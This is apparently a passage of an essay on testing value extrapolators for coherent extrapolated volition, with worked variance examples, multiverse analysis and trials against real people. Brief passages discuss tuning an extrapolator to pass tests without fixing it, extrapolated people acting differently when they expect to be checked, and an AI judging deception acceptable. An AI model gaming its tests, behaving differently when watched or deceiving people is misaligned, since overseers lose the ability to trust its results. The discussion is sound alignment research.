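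Invented people are usually easier to extrapolate than real ones. A designer might write "Marta values tradition above comfort", whereas a real person might complain about tradition one day and defend it the next. Designers can make the test harder by revealing a character's values only through diaries, conversations and choices.

More seriously, designers have to decide what the correct extrapolation is. If they assume that wiser people want unified desires, they will probably write that assumption into their invented people. The extrapolator could then pass the test because it makes the same assumption. This kind of false pass is less likely with Fred, whose mistake is about a box, than with someone torn between duty and ambition.

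### Crossing people with extrapolators

With several extrapolators, designers can run every person through each one and see whether the results depend more on the person or on the extrapolator. Suppose a second extrapolator also gives its default a weight of 0.8, but its default is −5.

| Person | Default of 5 | Default of −5 | Person's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2.8 | −5.2 | −1.2 |
| Ben | 3.6 | −4.4 | −0.4 |
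| Cleo | 4.4 | −3.6 | 0.4 |
| Dev | 5.2 | −2.8 | 1.2 |
| Average | 4.0 | −4.0 | 0 |

One extrapolator's outputs all show support, and the other's all show opposition. The variance of the eight outputs, which is their average squared distance from the overall average of 0, is 16.8. The extrapolators' averages are 4 and −4, so differences between extrapolators account for 16 units of variance. Differences between the people's averages account for the other 0.8. About 95% of the variation comes from the choice of extrapolator.

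In this example the two parts add up to the total because changing the extrapolator moves everyone by the same amount, but often it would not. If the second extrapolator returned the correct positions, the people would account for 50% of the variance and the extrapolators for 28%. The remaining 22% would come from particular combinations of person and extrapolator, since the first extrapolator would move Ana much further than Dev. Designers should also run each combination several times, because a language model may answer the same question differently.

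Percentages of variance can mislead in both directions. If both extrapolators had a default of 5, their outputs would be identical and the people would account for 100% of the variance, but the reported unanimity would be just as spurious as before.

Real unanimity can score badly on the same measure. Suppose everyone's correct position is 4, and one extrapolator returns 4.1 for each person while the other returns 3.9. All the variance comes from the extrapolators, but both correctly place everyone in favour. Designers should look at the size of the differences as well as the percentages of variance, and check whether changing the extrapolator would change the decision.

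### Running every defensible setting

An extrapolator needs settings, such as how far to extrapolate and in what order people learn things. Using only one combination of settings hides how much the result depends on them. Statisticians have the same problem when they decide which participants to exclude or how to define a category.

In *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) recommend running an analysis with every reasonable combination of data-processing choices and reporting all the results. They reanalysed two studies of whether women's religious and political attitudes change with fertility. The original researchers had to decide which days counted as fertile, who counted as single, and whom to exclude.

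With the original choices, the first study found a statistically significant effect on religiosity. Steegen and colleagues found 120 reasonable combinations of choices, and only 7 gave a significant result. In the second study, 88 of 210 combinations gave one. Much of that variation depended on whether women who were dating one partner counted as single.

In specification-curve analysis, a closely related method, researchers plot the results and line each one up with the choices that produced it, so that readers can see which choices matter. According to *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), the method also puts more emphasis on statistical tests of the whole set of results.

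For CEV, this would mean that the programmers report every result instead of stopping at the first agreement. With five distances and two orders of evaluation, they would report all ten results. If people agreed in only one, the programmers could not present it alone.

Mara's case from the computer models of reflective equilibrium shows how much a full report can add. Two of the five sets of weights in the later simulations would make her adopt her neighbours' theory, two would make her keep her own, and one would leave her exactly undecided.

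The result depends heavily on which settings the designers include. Short and colleagues distinguish defensible settings, each of which a researcher could justify alone, from settings that are also equivalent for the purpose at hand. For example, a psychologist might measure performance by the percentage of correct answers or by a score that corrects for bias in people's responses. Both are common, but they measure different things.

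We can reasonably extrapolate what Fred would want after a year alone with books, or after fifty years of living with other people. These are different questions, so different answers need not mean that either is unreliable. It would be more worrying if everyone supported a proposal after learning history before economics, but opposed it after learning the same facts in the other order.

Designers could also produce a favourable report by adding or leaving out settings. If 3 of 10 settings produce agreement, adding ten slight variations of those three that also produce agreement raises the share from 30% to 65%. The percentage of settings that produce agreement is therefore not the probability that the agreement is real.

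*Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* (2025) recommends drawing the settings from many contributors, which makes such selection harder. For an extrapolation, the contributors should include people who disagree about what makes a person wiser, and they should settle the list before seeing any results. Arbital's editors similarly note that two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron can agree on how to measure it, especially before they know the answer.

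Even a complete list can't reveal an error common to every setting. If one language model does the extrapolating, the results for ten distances and two orders will all contain the same error.

### Comparing short extrapolations with real people

The most direct test would proceed as follows:

1. Record the views of several hundred people on a disputed question, along with their reasons.
2. Have the extrapolator predict what each person would think after receiving certain information and having two months to consider it, and seal the predictions.
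3. Give a randomly chosen half of the group that information and time.
4. Ask everyone again and compare the answers with the predictions.

The half of participants who receive nothing show how much people's answers change anyway. For the other half, researchers should compare the extrapolator's predictions with the actual answers on how many people agree, how varied their views are and who changes their mind. If only the averages match, the extrapolator may still understate disagreement.

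Extrapolation also assumes good conditions, so the participants need accurate information, enough rest and freedom from social pressure. Otherwise the extrapolator may look wrong only because it left out their tiredness or fear of embarrassment. If the extrapolator assumes something impossible, such as people thinking ten times faster, researchers have to remove that assumption, so the test can't show how well the extrapolator handles it.

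Shao's replays of human discussions of a card puzzle are the closest existing example, although Shao was testing predictions of group behaviour rather than extrapolated values. Shao decided in advance to count a human result as reproduced only if it fell within the simulation's 95% interval. The simulation failed this test for both agreement and improvement in accuracy.

Researchers should also fix the scoring before they see the results, because the choice of scoring can make the same groups look much better or worse. When only fully correct answers counted, 41.0% of human groups improved, compared with 60.7% of simulated groups in chat mode and 85.3% in reasoning mode. When Shao gave credit for partly correct answers, the human figure rose to 77.0%.

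Passing a short test is good evidence about short extrapolations. *Position* (2026), a paper on what values AI should have, contrasts CEV's output with accuracy and competence, which people can already check against the outside world. People can also check some of what an extrapolator does, such as predicting whether Fred would believe a map after someone explained it to him.

### Which tests would expose the earlier cases

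The table matches each case with the test most likely to expose spurious agreement. For the two philosophical theories, that test is a thought experiment.

| Case | Where the agreement can enter | Most useful test | Has anyone run it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEV's search for a procedure that coheres | Choosing a procedure because it produces agreement | Run every defensible setting | No, since nobody has built CEV |
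| Harsanyi's extended preferences | Putting the causes of preferences into the options | Control population, such as a town of people like Ivan | Only on paper |
| Smith's fully rational agents | The definition of a rational person | Invented people, such as the coherent Caligula | Only as a thought experiment |
| Computer models of reflective equilibrium | Weights, search rules and tie-breaking | Run every defensible setting | Partly, with five sets of weights |
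| Language models that simulate people | The model's own leanings and reasoning | Comparison with real people | Yes, for short readings and discussions |
| Several related extrapolators | Shared training, methods or assumptions | Run the same invented people through all of them | Not for extrapolated values |

Only the comparisons with real people come close to testing a working extrapolator on its intended task, and even those tested predictions of behaviour. Crossing people with extrapolators, as in the last row, would reveal differences between the extrapolators but miss an error they all share. Tests with invented people are better for catching a shared error because the designers know what the answers should be.

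### What the tests can miss

Movement towards the truth can look exactly like movement towards a default. Suppose good reasoning would move anyone four fifths of the way to a position of 5. The outputs of 2.8, 3.6, 4.4 and 5.2 would then be correct, and people would also be correct to remain unanimous after they all started 4 points lower. A moral realist would expect something like this on questions that have a true answer.

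Designers can sometimes tell shared values from effects of the procedure by changing the facts given to the extrapolator. If everyone supports a dam because it would prevent floods, designers can run the same people through the extrapolator again with a valley that never floods. Support should fall if it depends on the floods, but stay the same if it comes from a fixed default in favour of dams. But a moral belief such as "suffering is bad" may not depend on any fact that designers could change.

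Another obstacle is that researchers can run only short trials, in which a default's effect may be too small to detect. The earlier extrapolator, which keeps 80% of each person's distance from a default of 5 with each decade, has all four people in favour after four decades. After one year, it would have moved the group's average by only about 0.11. If its individual prediction errors had a standard deviation of 2, a trial would need about 1,300 people for an average error of that size to be twice its standard error.

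Designers can also adjust an extrapolator until it passes without fixing the underlying problem. They could keep some control populations secret, much as Shao held back 100 groups for the final test. Even then, an extrapolator might do well on clear-cut test cases but rely on its default for real people.

Arbital discusses a related problem in its plan to let extrapolated contributors veto the result. If extrapolated people expect someone to check their wishes, that might change the wishes. The plan would delete any such concern from them, but then they are not quite the people whose wishes the AI was meant to learn. It would be safer to make test runs and real runs indistinguishable to the extrapolated people.

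Tests aimed at spurious agreement can miss invented disagreement. Suppose four people have correct positions of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and an extrapolator doubles each person's distance from the group's average of 2.5. The outputs are −0.5, 1.5, 3.5 and 5.5, so one person wrongly appears to be opposed. If everyone's correct position were 4 lower, the average output would also be 4 lower, and the extrapolator would pass a control-population test that looked only at averages. Comparing each person's output with their planted value would reveal the error.

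Strict standards also reject some real agreement. If each of five independent tests wrongly rejected a real consensus 10% of the time, a rule that required passing all five would reject 41% of real consensuses. An AI that followed this rule would often fail to help people with something they all wanted.

### When the results are mixed

An AI's response to mixed results should depend on which test failed. If an extrapolator can't recover the values of invented people, neither agreement nor disagreement in its output is much evidence about whether real people share values. The AI should then treat that question as unanswered, as it would in Yudkowsky's design if the extrapolation were too chaotic.

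If the extrapolator passes that test but people agree only under some defensible settings, their future wishes may really depend on how they reflect. A permanent decision could then close off some of the directions they might take, so the AI has a good reason to keep several options open.

Averaging conflicting results would not safely settle the matter. With defaults of 5 and −5, averaging happens to put two of the four people on each side, which is correct. If the second default were −1, that extrapolator would return −2, −1.2, −0.4 and 0.4, which makes three of the four people opponents. The averages of the two extrapolators would then be 0.4, 1.2, 2 and 2.8, which would show unanimous support even though the two sets of results conflict.

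Waiting can also do harm, because if the dam's supporters are right, the valley may flood while the AI runs more tests. Yudkowsky suggests that CEV might need to provide only "emergency first aid", and guesses that people's wishes are more likely to converge when the need is more obvious. The AI could look for a smaller step that every credible result supports, such as temporary flood barriers, which would leave the decision about the dam open.

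Yudkowsky's greater readiness to act on warnings could also help. In one of his examples, people's distant future selves have an 80% chance of valuing cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody now understands. He would not encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but he would probably stop them from destroying it. This is sensible when the loss would be permanent. But a default can also produce a spurious warning, so if test results are mixed, a delay that people can review is better than a permanent ban.

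Another safeguard is to keep some limits outside the extrapolation. *Position* proposes requirements of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that even extrapolated wishes could not override. An AI under these limits would not deceive people even if it concluded that an idealized humanity approved of benevolent deception. This would protect people from acts based on spurious approval, but it would also block deception that an idealized humanity really did approve of.

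The AI can ask people directly about proposals they can already understand. The villagers may not know what they would want after fifty years of reflection, but they can say whether they accept temporary barriers this spring. Their answer would be evidence that did not come from an extrapolator. The AI could still influence the answer by how it explains the choice, so the dam's supporters and opponents should both help write the explanation.
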